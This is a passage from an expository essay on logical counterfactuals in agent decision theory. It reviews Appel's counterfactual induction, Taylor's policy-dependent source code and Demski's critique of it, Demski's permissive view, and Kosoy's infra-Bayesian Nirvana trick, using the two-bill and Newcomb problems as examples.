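Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a market. He gives two reasons for not using ordinary conditional probabilities. Traders can distort them for very little money once the condition's price is close to zero, as the rich trader did. People also don't seem to reason by dividing probabilities. To judge how a shortage of Estonian timber would affect the price of pencils, we imagine the shortage and ask what happens to pencils, without first estimating how likely the shortage is.

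In Appel's market, traders bet directly on what is true in the imagined world, even if that world is impossible. A claim's value depends on how hard it is to disprove. Suppose the shortest refutation of "the agent takes the $10" has 10,000 symbols, and that of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" has 100. The second claim is then worth at most about 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. A trader that paid 90 cents for it would lose nearly all of it, even though the agent never took the $10. This is a large advantage over the rich trader's refunded bets.

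The resulting values don't behave like ordinary probabilities. The values of a claim and its negation add up to 1, but the values of several mutually exclusive claims can add up to more than 1. Appel considers four events, exactly one of which must happen, each with a value of about ½. If the market priced them as probabilities, all four shares together would cost $1 and pay $2, and traders could profit without limit. He therefore allows the price of "one of these events happens" to be lower than the sum of the separate prices.

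Appel was fairly sure that values meeting his requirements always exist when the axioms are consistent by the rules of propositional logic, but he couldn't show this for one of the requirements. His market presumably also shares the original conjecture's weakness, since it would pay traders for agreeing with the shorter proof in Eisenstat's universe, where that proof is misleading.

### If the action were different, so was the program

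In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor argues that agents shouldn't need to reason about impossible worlds. She imagines a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and confirms that A outputs X. It still believes that it could have taken Y, but a world in which A outputs Y is logically incoherent, so reasoning about it must eventually reach a contradiction.

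Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is a fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain which action it will take, and it can use any conditionals it can prove. Once it knows its action, every conditional about the other action is trivially true, so someone who has thought for longer can't use those conditionals to judge the decision. Taylor acknowledges that spurious counterfactuals are a problem for this view, and says in the comments that the view probably needs the chicken rule.

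Her second alternative, which she came to prefer, is policy-dependent source code. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and one program can't produce two different policies. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, its code would have been another program, B, and it would have read B instead of A. This world contains no contradiction. But what the robot sees now depends on its whole policy, including what it does later, which makes the analysis harder.

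In the two-bill problem, Taylor's view blocks the spurious proof at its first step. The agent may be able to prove that program A takes the $5. But it believes that if it took the $10, its program would not be A. The proof therefore doesn't rule out taking the $10, and supposing that the agent takes it leads to nothing absurd. Taylor concludes that this agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

Demski replied that this only moves the contradictions further back. If the programmers wrote A, supposing that the agent has program B conflicts with the process by which they wrote its program. Taylor accepts that the supposition implies things about the past, and expects those implications to lead back to something that could consistently have been different, such as the initial conditions or a random event.

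Demski also asks how the agent would know what program B does. A good prior won't tell it how source code is connected to behaviour, because that takes logical reasoning. An agent that does this reasoning faces "the usual questions about spurious counterfactuals, chicken rule, exploration, and Troll Bridge". Taylor thinks only some of these questions return. She thinks exploration is about learning a good model of the world, which every approach needs. She says that whether Troll Bridge is a problem depends on how the agent imagines its altered program. If it imagines A with a special exception for this one decision, a troll could punish such programs for being stupid.

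His strongest objection concerns an agent that has faced the two bills many times and learned to take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it has to imagine a world in which a program with the same history takes the $5. The most probable such world may be very unlike the real one, and the $5 bill might be worth $100 there.

Demski sketches how this could keep misleading the agent. The example has one program for each number N. Program N has the agent's usual habits, except that after at least N days, it takes the $5 if it has done so on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these programs are in worlds with far higher rewards than ours, the first such program is likely to appear by about N = 10. Whenever the agent's share of $5 days falls to 10%, it can imagine being that program, but only if it takes the $5 again. It would never learn to take the $10 on more than 90% of days, and would average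 $9.50 a day or less.

Demski admits that he is guessing how the agent would reason, since Taylor hadn't given a decision procedure. Taylor answers that the alternative is stranger, because it requires a program that always picks the larger sum to pick the smaller one, whereas it is easy to imagine that the agent isn't a perfect maximiser. She seems right about which world is more coherent, but this doesn't show that the more coherent world is a better guide to action. In the cosmic-ray example, the world in which damaged circuits cause the better action is coherent, yet considering it leads the agent to choose badly. Taylor compares her view to evidential decision theory, and she compares Demski's objection to the smoking lesion problem.

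### Leaving the counterfactuals to the agent

An agent may not need a procedure to produce its counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a "permissive" theory in which they are basic beliefs, much like a Bayesian's prior probabilities. The main constraint is that if the agent believes B would follow from an action and then takes the action, B must be true. The agent always takes the action that looks best, without a chicken rule or an exploration step.

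A proof that it takes the $5 wouldn't affect such an agent's estimate of the $10. But if it starts out believing that the $10 would bring nothing, it can only learn otherwise by taking the $10. The agent would do this deliberately if it expected the information to be worth the cost. Demski prefers such deliberate exploration to forced exploration, which would eventually lead the agent into any trap.

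He hopes someone can prove that such an agent learns whatever it needs to know unless it believes in traps. He expects the theorem to need further assumptions, including some that exclude problems like Newcomb's. Demski rejects the permissive theory because of his Dutch book argument.

### Unlimited reward for defying a forecast

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Appel, comes closest to the chicken rule. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe their environment. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains to Filan that a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that worst-case value. Averaging over the set would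 lose this guarantee, because the average is a single distribution that may not match reality.

A predictor that simulates the agent is an example of an environment the agent can't fully describe, because the agent can't simulate the predictor in return. The "Nirvana trick" represents it indirectly. For every policy the agent might follow, the hypothesis includes an environment in which the predictor has forecast that policy. If the agent ever departs from the forecast, it enters Nirvana, an imaginary state with unlimited reward. In Newcomb's problem, this gives:

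| Agent's choice | Forecast of one box | Forecast of two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An environment that offers unlimited reward is never the worst case if another offers a finite reward. Only the entries with a correct forecast therefore matter, so the agent takes one box. Kosoy says that in problems of this type the theory behaves more or less like functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it controlled every instance of its own decision procedure.

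The trick is very similar to putting ∞ at the start of Benson-Tilsen's lists. Both make an action look irresistible if we suppose the agent won't take it. The agent never collects the reward in either case, with the lists because PA is sound, and with this trick because the agent always assumes the worst. An agent that assumed the best would expect to reach Nirvana whatever it did, so it would instead need an unlimited punishment for departing from the forecast.

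With the two bills, the trick prevents the harm self-prediction can do. In the environment that predicts the agent will take the $5, taking the $10 brings unlimited reward, so this environment can't lower the worst case for the $10. In the environment that predicts the agent will take the $10, doing so brings $10. The worst case is therefore $10 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, so the agent takes the $10 without ever having tried it.

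This works because the hypothesis already includes the right payoff for taking the $10 when that choice is correctly predicted. Suppose instead that the agent's only hypothesis is that the $10 bill has some fixed value between $0 and $10. In the worst case the bill is worth nothing, so the agent always takes the $5. Trying the $10 once wouldn't improve the worst case, since the bill might still be worthless. The theory's guarantee holds, but only for $5 a day. The agent can do better if it also gives some probability to a more definite hypothesis and is patient enough to test it. It then explores for the value of the information, like Demski's permissive agent. The results on learning generally have to assume that there are no traps.

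The trick also has trouble with forecasts about situations that never arise. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, one possible environment contains the forecast that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the large one full. The large box is always empty there, so an agent that would leave the small box if the large one were full can never contradict the forecast. It never enters Nirvana, and its worst case is the $1,000 in the small box. An agent that would take both boxes has the same worst case, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the better policy.

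If the predictor sometimes filled the box by mistake, even once in a billion cases, the agent would have a chance to defy the forecast, and an unlimited reward multiplied by that chance would still be unlimited. With a perfect predictor the chance is zero, but the theory treats it as infinitesimal. Counting Nirvana as the highest ordinary reward in every later round would simplify the mathematics, but that reward is finite, so it can be too small to matter when the forecast concerns a very unlikely situation or one in the distant future.
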